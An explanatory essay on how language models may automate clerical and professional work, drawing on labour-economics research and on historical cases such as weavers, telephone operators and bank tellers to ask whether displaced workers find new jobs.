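# Why AI may automate both clerical and professional work, and whether displaced workers can still move up

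## The claim and the terms it rests on

Automation means using machines for tasks that employers would otherwise pay people to do. For most of the industrial era, it took over physical work and, later, office work that follows fixed rules. Many of the workers it displaced, or their children, moved into jobs that called for thinking or dealing with people. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the work in those jobs too, mainly through language models. These programs learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

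Two ordinary office tasks show how wide that reach is. A customer asks an online shop for a refund. The support agent looks up the order, checks the date against the refund policy, sees that the parcel arrived damaged, issues the refund and writes a short apology. At an investment firm, a junior analyst reads three companies' annual reports, pulls out the debt figures, decides which of them should worry the firm and writes a two-page memo for a senior colleague. The support job usually requires a high school diploma, and the analyst's job usually requires a degree.

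One language model can now attempt both tasks. If it is connected to the shop's order system, it can handle the refund from start to finish (a model that can use software tools in this way is called an AI agent). If it is given the annual reports, it can draft the memo. People already use language models for both kinds of work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found customer service representatives and financial analysts among the occupations whose tasks appear most often in its usage data.

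### Five premises

From cases like these some economists and technologists draw a conclusion about the whole labour market. The argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier machines displaced workers from some tasks and left others to people.
2. The tasks left to people included most mental and interpersonal work, and growing demand for that work absorbed people.
3. Language models do both routine office work and skilled mental work.
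4. The destinations that remain are too small, closed to the people displaced, or soon automated too.
5. Human labour could therefore lose its market value, as horse labour did once engines could do what horses did, a comparison that the economist Wassily Leontief made in the 1980s.

Patent records give some support to the first two premises. *What jobs will be most affected by AI?* (Eberly, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings Institution podcast, discusses a study that matches the text of patents since 1850 with lists of the tasks in each occupation. For most of that time, new technology affected manual tasks. When computers extended it to mental work, the losses were mainly in routine clerical jobs. Over the twentieth century, demand shifted towards occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Lawrence Schmidt, one of the study's economists, said the patents had almost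 never involved interpersonal tasks.

Premise 3 breaks with that record. When the economists applied the same model to AI, the occupations it identified had the opposite profile, with more education, higher pay and more women. The refund matters here as much as the memo, because calming an annoyed customer is partly an interpersonal task.

The argument depends most on premise 4. If language models do a great deal of office work but hospitals, building firms and trades that do not yet exist need more workers, the result is a large displacement of a familiar kind. The premise also joins three different claims with an "or", and one can be true while the others are false. A clerk of 58 may be unable to move into nursing even while hospitals are short of nurses, though her granddaughter may be able to. So premise 4 can hold for one generation of office workers and fail for the next, which would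 mean real hardship but fall far short of premise 5. To support the conclusion about horses, the premise has to remain true for nearly everyone.

### Tasks, jobs and what AI does to them

A task is one piece of work, such as answering a billing question. A job is a set of tasks. The person who answers billing questions may also train new colleagues, calm angry callers and report faults to the engineers. Machines take over tasks, and what happens to the job depends on what share of its tasks is automated.

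The economists in Eberly and colleagues gave examples of technology taking over one task in a job and of it taking over almost all of them. Dimitris Papanikolaou, a finance professor, hands his copy-editing to a chatbot and spends the time on research. The same technology may be able to do almost everything a front-line call-centre worker does, leaving that worker no other task to move to. Molly Kinder, who interviewed the economists, gave the earlier example of law offices, where computers took over most of what legal secretaries did, especially typing and note-taking, but only part of what lawyers did. In the patent study, employment fell in occupations where technology took over most of the tasks, while innovation confined to a fraction of a job's tasks did less damage.

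Displacement happens when a machine takes over tasks that workers were paid to do. Reabsorption happens when those workers, or the generation after them, find paid work elsewhere. A bank that installs a cheque-sorting machine displaces the clerk who sorted cheques. If she moves to a hospital's billing office, the economy has reabsorbed her. If she never works again but her daughter becomes a nurse instead of following her into the bank, the economy has reabsorbed the family's labour, though not hers. These cases often look the same in occupational statistics. Papanikolaou made a similar point about the patent study, which tracks the number of jobs in an occupation, not what happened to the people who held them.

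A task is routine if somebody can write it down in full as explicit steps, regardless of how often it comes up or how dull it is. Working out the late fee on an overdue bill is routine because it only requires multiplying the number of days by the daily rate and stopping at the legal maximum. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into rules. An experienced support agent can often hear that a polite caller is about to cancel the contract but would struggle to explain how, so this judgement isn't routine even if the agent makes it forty times a day.

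Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The measure Anthropic uses starts with a scale that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues devised in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could let a worker do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. A task can score high even if nobody uses AI for it. For example, authorising drug refills scores 1, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Law, existing software and the need for a human check can all slow or prevent the use of AI for a task.

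Observed exposure therefore also counts how much people actually use AI for the work. In Anthropic's version, a task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight where the model does it automatically and half weight where the model helps a person. The company then averages the results, weighted by the time each task takes. In an invented support job of 40 hours a week, the model answers simple queries on its own (20 hours), helps the agent draft replies to hard ones (10 hours), and plays no part in training new staff (10 hours). Observed exposure is (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0) ÷ 40, or 62.5 percent.

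The two measures can differ widely. For computer and mathematical occupations, the company estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks and that Claude covered 33 percent. The lower figure reflects one company's customers at one moment, and it will change as models and people's use of them change.

The half weight reflects the distinction between substituting and complementary use. In substituting use, AI does a task in place of a worker, as when the shop's system sends a refund email that nobody reads first. In complementary use, AI helps a worker do the task, as when an agent gets a draft, corrects it and sends it. Complementary use is sometimes harmless to employment, but it can also reduce it. If drafts let each agent handle twice as many messages and customers send no more than before, the shop needs half as many agents. Whether it cuts staff depends largely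 on the scale effect, which is the extra demand for workers when automation makes a product cheaper and people buy more of it.

### Who does clerical and customer-facing work

Clerical work is office work that records, checks, files, schedules or passes on information. Customer-facing work is done in contact with customers by phone, in writing or in person, such as support, sales and counter service. The two overlap. A receptionist schedules appointments and greets visitors, and a bank teller records a deposit while talking to the customer.

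American statistics do not follow this division exactly. The nearest official category is "office and administrative support", which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes as preparing and organising documents, tracking products and providing information to the public. It includes customer service representatives, secretaries, bookkeeping clerks, receptionists and tellers. It also includes couriers and letter carriers, about 1.3 million people whose work is largely physical. BLS counts cashiers and shop assistants under sales instead. The median wage in the office group was $47,450 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations, and most of its jobs require no more than a high school diploma.

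In its household survey, BLS counted 16.4 million people in office and administrative support in 2025, one in ten workers. Women held 70.5 percent of these jobs, compared with 47.1 percent of all jobs.

| Occupation (US, 2025 average) | People employed | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support, whole group | 16,444,000 | 70.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,600,000 | 64.8% |
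| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,491,000 | 91.9% |
| General office clerks | 1,436,000 | 80.5% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,254,000 | 82.7% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 1,247,000 | 89.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 229,000 | 70.4% |
| Tellers | 224,000 | 76.6% |
| Cashiers (in the sales group) | 2,490,000 | 68.5% |
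| Retail salespersons (in the sales group) | 2,661,000 | 47.0% |
| All occupations | 163,493,000 | 47.1% |

Office support workers, cashiers and retail salespersons together number about 21.6 million, or 13 percent of American workers, and roughly two thirds of them are women. Office support employs 14.4 percent of working women aged 25 to 34 but 17.8 percent of those aged 55 to 64, who have fewer years left to retrain. It employs 5.6 percent of working men of all ages.

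The employer survey, which counts payroll jobs and leaves out the self-employed, gives a somewhat different total. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) put office and administrative support at 17.75 million jobs in May 2025, and customer service representatives at 2.6 million, almost exactly the household figure. By this count, office and administrative support is the largest occupational group in the American economy, with 11.4 percent of employment, according to BLS's *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. The group was larger two years earlier, with 12.2 percent of employment, according to BLS's *18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023* (2024).

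That looks like a decline, but the household survey shows the group growing by about 650,000 people between 2024 and 2025. Both changes are weak evidence of a trend. The employer estimates pool three years of responses, while the 2025 household averages omit October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, and use updated population figures.

In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, sorted occupations by how far generative AI could automate their tasks. According to the summary by Párraga Pérez (2025), *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in the most exposed group, where clerical jobs predominate. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, reported that 916 million farm workers made up 26.1 percent of world employment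 in 2023. That implies about 3.5 billion workers in all, of whom roughly 115 million would be in the most exposed group. This is only a rough guide to the number of clerical workers, because the group includes some digital occupations outside clerical work and may not include every clerk.

Women are also over-represented in the most exposed jobs worldwide, though less heavily than in American offices. These jobs account for 4.7 percent of women's employment and 2.4 percent of men's, according to Northeast Herald's *UN-led study reveals AI threatens one in four jobs*. Since they make up 3.3 percent of all jobs, those figures imply that women hold somewhat more than half of them. In high-income countries, where more people work in offices, the shares are 9.6 percent for women and 3.5 percent for men, according to eTrade for all.

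### A lost job, a smaller share, a collapse in demand

Warnings about AI and work often slide between three outcomes that call for different evidence.

An occupation can nearly disappear while overall employment remains high. In May 2025, American employers had 3,430 telephone operators left out of 155.5 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). An occupation can also keep hiring while it shrinks for years. BLS projects a decline in office and administrative support jobs between 2025 and 2035, but still expects about 1.7 million openings a year as people leave the field permanently.

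The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers for their work, rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. It can fall without labour becoming worthless. Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. Machines then raise income to 200 and wages to 80. The labour share has dropped from 60 to 40 percent, but the same workforce earns a third more, and nobody need have lost a job. Such a change could still matter a great deal for inequality and political power.

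Total demand for human work can collapse. Employers would then be unwilling, for almost any kind of work, to pay a worker's upkeep cost, which is the least it takes to keep someone available for work. This is the only outcome that resembles what happened to horses, and the only one that premise 5 is about.

A disaster for office workers could still fall short of a general collapse in employment. Anthropic calculates that if every American worker in the tenth most exposed to AI lost their job and found no other, unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent. That is higher than the 10 percent reached in the 2007–2009 recession, but 87 percent of the labour force would still have work.

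Much of the best historical evidence compares occupations with one another, so it cannot settle premise 5. Papanikolaou stressed in his conversation with Kinder that the patent study shows which jobs gained relative to others, but that "there's very little we can say about the overall level". Demand for lawyers can rise relative to demand for legal secretaries whether demand for both is growing or falling. Telling those cases apart requires figures on pay and employment across the whole economy.

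## How displaced workers found new work before AI

Displaced workers, or their children, have found new work through three channels. The first is the scale effect, in which an industry that automates may sell so much more at lower prices that it needs extra workers for the tasks machines can't do. If people buy only a little more, they have money left over for other things, and the firms that make those things hire. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. All three can operate at once, but together they won't necessarily create enough jobs.

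Two economists, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, put these channels into a single account that much later research uses. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also cuts costs, and the resulting growth in output and incomes raises demand for people in the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines raise it further (the reinstatement effect). In simplified form:

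*change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect*

The productivity effect includes both extra sales of the cheaper product and extra spending on other products, and its size depends on how much money the machine saves. A machine that does a clerk's work for 2 percent less than her wage displaces her as completely as one that does it for 90 percent less, but it frees almost no money to pay for anyone else's work.

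### Cheaper products and more customers

How far the scale effect protects jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when a price falls by 1 percent. Suppose labour is a cloth mill's only cost, wages stay the same, and competition forces the mill to pass every saving on to its customers. Let *a* be the new amount of labour needed per yard of cloth divided by the old amount, and let *e* be the elasticity. The price is then multiplied by *a*, and sales are multiplied by *a*^(−*e*). Employment is labour per yard times yards sold, so it is multiplied by *a* × *a*^(−*e*), or *a*^(1−*e*).

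A loom that halves the labour per yard (*a* = 0.5) then has these effects:

| Elasticity (*e*) | Price, compared with before | Cloth sold | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 141% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 200% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 283% | 141% |

Economists call demand elastic when *e* is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. Firms also pay for materials, rent and machines, so saving labour lowers prices by less than it would if labour were the only cost. If labour is half the cost and the other half stays the same, halving the labour needed for each unit cuts the price by only a quarter. Even with *e* at 1.5, sales then rise by 54 percent and employment falls to 77 percent of its old level.

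Demand for a product can change from elastic to inelastic over time. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, estimated that the elasticity of demand in American industries fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. At the cotton elasticities, halving the labour per yard would have more than doubled the industry's jobs in 1810 and nearly halved them in 1995.

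Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. Almost anyone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but people buy cotton curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is too expensive for most uses, each price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have the clothes, sheets and curtains they want, a further cut leads to few.

Labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans came to use 100 times as much cotton cloth, so making it took about three times as much labour. In 1958 the United States had more than 300,000 production workers weaving broad cloth and more than 500,000 making steel. By 2011 those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. Imports caused some of the loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology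 and changing demand.

The elasticities are less certain than they look, because Bessen assumed that the values people place on a product's uses follow a particular bell-like curve (a lognormal distribution). Under that assumption, elasticity always falls as the price falls. He could use the data to estimate how fast it fell and when it passed 1, but not to test whether it fell at all. The rise and later fall in jobs doesn't depend on the assumption. Productivity kept growing throughout, so sales must have grown faster than productivity at first and more slowly later.

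All of this also requires that people still do part of the work, because if machines do a whole job, higher sales bring no work to the people who used to do it. Bessen went through the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. The others that shrank or vanished usually did so for other reasons. Telegraph operators, for instance, lost their work because customers stopped sending telegrams. Partial automation sometimes accompanied job growth, even in offices. For example, the number of paralegals rose as law firms adopted software that searches documents for evidence. Bessen limited the forecast to the following 10 or 20 years, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations completely.

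### Money left over for other things

When demand is inelastic, the industry sheds workers but its customers save money. If the mill with an elasticity of 0.5 had 100 weavers earning a dollar a day, customers who used to spend $100 a day on its cloth now spend $71. The $29 they save equals what the 29 dismissed weavers used to earn. If the customers spend it on haircuts, and barbers also earn a dollar a day, there is work for 29 more barbers.

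The numbers in this example work out neatly because the mill passes on the whole saving and because labour is the only cost of both cloth and haircuts. If the owner keeps the $29 and buys more machines, or if customers spend it on something that takes little labour to make, the saving creates fewer jobs.

Dismissed workers are also customers. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates keeps all the wages it saves, while other firms bear most of the sales lost when its former workers stop spending. Each firm therefore has reason to automate more than is good for firms as a group. This result is theoretical, and the paper describes past displacement as largely self-correcting.

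Over the long run, American history fits the more hopeful version. Roughly four in ten workers were on farms around 1900, and about one in fifty were by 2000. Factories took in many of those who left. They employed nearly a third of nonfarm workers in the early 1950s but employ less than a tenth today. Most job growth since the early 1950s has been in services such as health care, education, retail and office work. Earlier generations therefore found work partly in the clerical jobs that AI now affects, and these jobs were especially important for women.

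Differences in demand explain much of the shift from farm to factory work. According to figures Bessen cites, labour productivity in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year between the mid-nineteenth century and the early twentieth. In cotton and steel it grew by about 3 percent a year over much of the nineteenth century. Despite these similar rates, farming's share of employment fell while factory jobs multiplied. People can eat only so much more bread when it gets cheaper, but in 1850 they still wanted far more cloth than they had.

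Much of the new employment came from new firms. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used Census records to follow American employers as computers spread. Between 1982 and 1998, firms hiring their first employees added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of nearly a million a year. Part of this difference is due to how the jobs are counted, since a firm in its first year can only add jobs. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later held 42 percent of all payroll jobs. Many displaced workers therefore had to find a different employer, and often one that did not yet exist when they lost their job.

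The timing was also bad for displaced workers. In industries more exposed to automation patents, employment at established firms had already fallen behind by 1982. Offsetting growth at newer firms appeared later, and the estimate is so imprecise (5.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.2) that the growth may not have happened.

### Work that had no name in 1940

New tasks are harder to count than lost ones, but in 2024 David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured new work by comparing the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has kept since 1940. They estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018, and 74 percent of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940, as Esposito and Zhang report. According to the summary in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a substantial part of this new work came from innovations that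 made workers more capable rather than from those that took over their tasks.

New job titles are the best evidence that the economy keeps producing work nobody planned for, but they don't always represent new kinds of work. A new title may describe something that hardly existed before, such as software engineering, or a narrower version of an old trade. Sometimes it reflects a change in the index of job titles. Jobs with titles added during the 1940s made up 26.7 percent of labour in 1950, which Esposito and Zhang attribute partly to a reorganisation of the index.

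The trend is uncertain for the same reason. By Autor and colleagues' method, job titles added in the preceding decade accounted for 3.8 percent of labour in 1990 and 11.4 percent in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin compared the lists differently and got 8.2 percent for 1990 and 4.4 percent for 2000. Because one series nearly triples while the other nearly halves, neither series is enough to tell whether computers sped up the creation of new work.

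Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded from industry data that the balance between displacement and reinstatement had worsened well before language models. They attributed slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In a separate study of industrial robots, which *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* summarises, they found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That study compared local labour markets, so it could miss jobs that cheaper goods created elsewhere in the country.

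### Which occupations gained

The new jobs were unevenly spread. The most detailed evidence comes from the patent study by Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) in *Technology and Labor Markets*, which the Brookings podcast is based on.

The economists first used a language model to condense American patents from 1836 to 2024 into short descriptions. A second model searched the web and listed about fourteen tasks for every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. The economists then converted the patent and task descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the pair was among the closest 5 percent. By this measure, the automatic telephone exchange was close to the work of telephone operators, the washing machine to that of laundresses, and patents for online shopping to that of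 billing clerks.

Schmidt and colleagues measured each occupation's average exposure across its tasks and how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them, then compared both with employment over the next ten or twenty years. An average exposure one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between a typical occupation and one more exposed than five in six others) was associated with 11 to 13 percentage points less employment growth over a decade. Among occupations with the same average exposure, a similar increase in concentration was associated with 6 to 7 points more growth. When an industry's own patenting sped up, employment across its occupations tended to grow faster, as one would expect if better and cheaper products attract customers.

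Inventors may have targeted occupations that were already declining, so the patents could be a result of the decline rather than its cause. To check, the economists predicted patents in one field from earlier breakthroughs in others, such as computing patents from advances in data storage, and got much the same results. But the link between patents and occupational decline was weak between 1880 and 1920, when census definitions were changing and factories were hiring many immigrants.

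From 1910 to 2020, employment in the most educated occupations grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated, comparing the top and bottom fifths of employment. Technology accounts for an estimated 1.1 points of that gap. Employment of managers, professionals and technicians grew 2.1 points a year faster than that of production, transport and construction workers, with technology accounting for 0.9 points. But employment in low-paid services such as cleaning and food preparation also grew faster than in those middling manual jobs, by 1.7 points a year. Displaced factory workers therefore had openings both above and below their old jobs. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports Autor's view that computers, too, pushed many people from middling jobs into less skilled and worse-paid ones.

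In this account, educated workers did well because machines mostly took over manual tasks, which made up little of their work. Until about 1970, inventions related to mental tasks were even associated with employment growth in the occupations concerned. After 1960, as computers spread, that association turned negative (the two periods overlap because each estimate covers sixty years). The few inventions related to interpersonal tasks had no clear effect in any period.

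The method has weak points. Christina Patterson, an economist who commented on the study, asked a language model for a telephone operator's tasks and got twelve, most of them fragments of connecting a call. Such a list can make an invention that eliminates one central task look like one that affects many small ones. She also suggested that the concentration result may have arisen because occupations survived when the machine missed their main task, rather than because workers saved their jobs by shifting to other tasks. If so, an occupation whose main task AI can do would get little protection from its remaining tasks.

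### The projection for AI

Schmidt and colleagues then used their model to estimate how AI would affect the same occupations over ten years. They assumed AI can do mental tasks that take a person less than a year of preparation, is half as effective at those that take one to five years, and can't do any that take longer. They also assumed its price falls by about 14 percent a year, as the price of computers did between 1984 and 2015. As a check, they replaced their own guess about which tasks AI can do with the exposure scores of Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.

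| Projected yearly change in labour demand, compared with middle-wage jobs | Main version | With Eloundou's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | −0.59% | −1.05% |
| Sales and professional workers | −0.29% | −0.82% |
| Clerical and technical workers | −0.85% | −1.12% |

Demand for the most educated occupations is projected to fall by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated. The old pattern reverses because a machine that does mental work affects people in proportion to how much of their job is mental, so electricians fare better than accountants. Female-dominated occupations also lose ground in the projection, which Papanikolaou attributed to the number of women in clerical and administrative work. Michèle Tertilt, another economist at the conference, found this surprising, since teaching, nursing and childcare are done mostly by women and seem hard to automate.

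The direction of the result follows largely from the assumption that AI does mental tasks but not manual ones. William Kerr, the study's other commentator, objected that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots, and that "all bets are off" once robots are included. The five-year limit is also a choice, and language models already do some work beyond it. The estimated sizes are even less certain, since the figure for sales and professional workers nearly triples when the exposure scores change.

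If the main version of the model is right, demand for clerical and technical workers would be about 8 percent lower after ten years than if it had kept pace with demand for middle-wage jobs. For sales and professional workers, it would be about 3 percent lower. These shifts between occupations are modest, but the model gives only relative changes, so it could not show an overall collapse in demand. It also leaves out new tasks, which were a major source of work in the past.

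### The handloom weavers

The long-term record of displaced workers finding new work is reassuring mainly because it combines results across whole industries and generations. English cotton workers, for example, went through two waves of mechanization within about forty years, and the second was far worse for them.

Spinning machines arrived in the 1770s and took work from people who spun yarn at home. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, which raised demand for weavers, and many spinners moved into handloom weaving. The economist David Ricardo had good reason to tell Parliament in 1819 that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour".

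The power loom reduced handweavers' earnings. One loom could produce more cloth than ten to twenty handweavers, and it had to be in a factory, where relatively few new workers were needed. Handloom weavers in the cotton industry averaged 240 pence (one pound) a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine, which draws on work by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In two Lancashire towns, weaving families' earnings halved in the five years from 1814.

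These figures are not adjusted for the cost of living, so they may misstate how much less weavers could buy. Comparing their pay with that of factory workers avoids this problem. Factory pay stayed near 120 pence a week, while weavers went from earning twice that to earning less. The spinners' earlier success may have made matters worse by bringing more people into weaving, the trade that the next machine took over. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book, conceding that machinery could "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer".

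The weavers' ruin is compatible with Bessen's findings. The power loom reached American mills in 1814, and Bessen dates the great rise in American cotton consumption from its arrival. Demand was highly elastic, and textile employment grew for generations. An industry can gain jobs from a machine that impoverishes the people who did the work before, if the new jobs are in other places and require different skills. The weavers' case also shows that an occupation that takes in displaced workers can later be mechanized itself, as weaving was by the power loom after taking them in for about a generation.

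### The worker and the next generation

Schmidt and colleagues followed age groups from one census to the next and found that declining occupations lost existing workers as well as newcomers. Adjustment to new machines would have been gentler if young people had avoided these occupations while those already in them stayed until retirement. In occupations with one standard deviation more exposure, about 11 percent fewer workers aged 46 to 65 remained a decade later than in less exposed work. The difference was about 7 percent for those aged 26 to 45 and too small to distinguish from zero for those aged 16 to 25.

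The census figures do not follow individuals, so some of the older workers may have left for something better. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues, whose results Kerr cites, used Swedish records that do follow individuals to track people who were working in 1986 in occupations that later shrank by a quarter or more. By 2013 those people had worked 2.1 percent fewer years than similar workers in other occupations and had earned 5 percent less in total. Those who started at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale had earned about 10 percent less. Most of the people in the study evidently found other work. Sweden has an extensive welfare state and the decline was gradual, so the losses could be larger where neither is true. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) likewise expected disruptive moves into new industries even if automation causes no mass unemployment.

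In many families, then, the children moved up rather than the displaced workers themselves. In the discussion with Eberly and colleagues, Molly Kinder pointed to American women in the 1980s and 1990s, who were going to college in large numbers and entering better-paid professions as secretarial jobs declined. She thought they did so because discrimination had eased and better jobs had opened up, and doubted that fear of computers was the reason. Those jobs turned out to be the ones that computers affected least. A secretary's daughter who takes the same route today will often enter a profession whose tasks language models can already do in part.

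## What earlier office machines did to clerks, operators and tellers

Many of the workers who left farms and factories found office jobs, but employers were mechanising office work at the same time. Automatic telephone exchanges, cash machines, word processors and accounting software each took over some clerical tasks and left others to people. Their effect on jobs and pay depended largely on which tasks remained.

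### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2 percent of employed American women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which dominated the telephone business, was by then the country's largest employer. Automatic exchanges took over local calls. Turning a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they connected the two lines. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which required more experience.

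Automatic telephone exchanges existed long before they displaced many operators. Inventors had developed one by the early 1890s, but AT&T began adopting the technology only in 1919 and finished in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the links between operators' work and nearly everything else AT&T did. The company had to adapt both its organisation and the machine before they worked together, and even then automation was profitable only in larger markets.

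Because of this slow spread, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could measure what the machine did to workers. AT&T's regional companies often converted similar cities years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually switched all at once, within minutes. The paper dates the change in 261 such cities from company archives and newspaper reports, then compares them before and after with about 2,600 cities that still had manual exchanges in 1940. AT&T tended to automate where its network was growing, which could have made the effects look milder than they were, but allowing for city size and expected job growth did not alter the results.

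The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched to automatic dialing. This figure covers only white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, because AT&T hired few others and no Black operators until after 1940. Since operators came and went quickly, many more women lost a possible first job than were working as operators at any one time.

Because women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that descendants had put online to trace about 27,000 women already working as operators from one census to the next. They compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that had replaced their manual exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Those who had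 been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any paid work. Operators of all ages who did work were in occupations that paid about 5 to 6 percent less than those of operators in cities with manual exchanges. Only 41 percent of all the women in the comparison were working a decade later, with or without a new exchange. The effects would probably have been larger in a job that people kept for life.

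Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. Operator jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points as a share of their employment, but restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and work as a typist, stenographer or secretary by 0.5, which made up most of the loss. Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial jobs at similar pay, while teenagers more often became waitresses and earned less.

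Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes, for example. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, which is the reinstatement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Cheaper calls do not explain the new jobs, because telephone companies typically raised their rates when they installed the new exchanges.

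The employment rate of young women barely moved, but the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. That is slightly more than the share of all young women who lost the chance of an operator's job, so the study cannot firmly rule out a fall of the same size. It also cannot rule out a wage change of up to 10 percent. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after the switch to dial. Recovery elsewhere also depended on firms wanting more letters typed, which a dial exchange could not do, and displaced workers may not have a similar advantage now.

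### Bank tellers

Cash machines reached American banks in the 1970s and took over two of the teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Yet teller jobs grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine*. The essayist David Oks notes that economists often use this example to show that automation need not destroy jobs.

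Bessen (2015) explains it mainly by the scale effect. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to operate, and banks competing for customers opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas. Handling cash also became a less important part of the teller's job, and banks wanted tellers who could get to know customers, particularly small businesses, and sell them other services.

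Bessen's own figures suggest that the new branches made up for most of the loss. If the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of branches grew by 43 percent, urban branches ended up with about 7 percent fewer tellers overall. Banks probably also expanded because Congress removed most limits on opening branches across state lines in 1994, not only because branches had become cheaper. Banks began installing cash machines rapidly only in the mid-1990s, so the machines can explain little of the growth in teller jobs before then.

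The growth has since reversed. There were 502,700 teller jobs in 2016, according to an older official handbook entry that CareerPlanner reproduces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, counts 339,200 in 2025, a third fewer, and expects 294,500 by 2035. (The household survey's figure is lower, at 224,000.) The Bureau still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who leave.

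Mobile banking differs from cash machines mainly in that it gives customers less reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines made branches cheaper to run. *Bank competition amid digital disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the gradual arrival of 3G mobile networks across the United States to separate the effect of mobile banking from other changes. Where 3G arrived, more people banked by phone and banks cut back their branch networks, especially in counties with younger populations. Some banks that depended heavily on branches kept them open and widened the gap between the interest they charged and the interest they paid. The study measures branches rather than tellers, but almost all tellers work in branches.

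The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects fewer tellers in each remaining branch. Newer machines can do some of the work that the original cash machine left to people, such as issuing debit cards and detecting counterfeit notes, and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several sites. Tellers were a good example of a job surviving automation for about three decades, until a different technology reduced demand for branches.

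### Typists, bookkeepers and inventory clerks

Some of the young women who could no longer become operators typed letters instead, but computers later eliminated most of that work. Changing a paragraph on a typewriter could mean retyping the page and the pages after it. Word processors let typists change only the paragraph, and many managers began to type their own letters. Similarly, when a bookkeeper corrected one entry in a spreadsheet, the program recalculated every total that depended on it.

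Few people still work in jobs that consist almost entirely of typing or entering data, but there are still many secretaries and bookkeepers, who also do other work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists employment in 2025 and the projected change by 2035.

| Occupation (US) | Jobs, 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Median yearly pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
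| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | −34.4% | $49,280 |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% | $41,340 |
| Tellers | 339,200 | −13.2% | $43,030 |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 827,700 | −7.6% | $45,260 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,889,800 | −6.0% | $47,540 |
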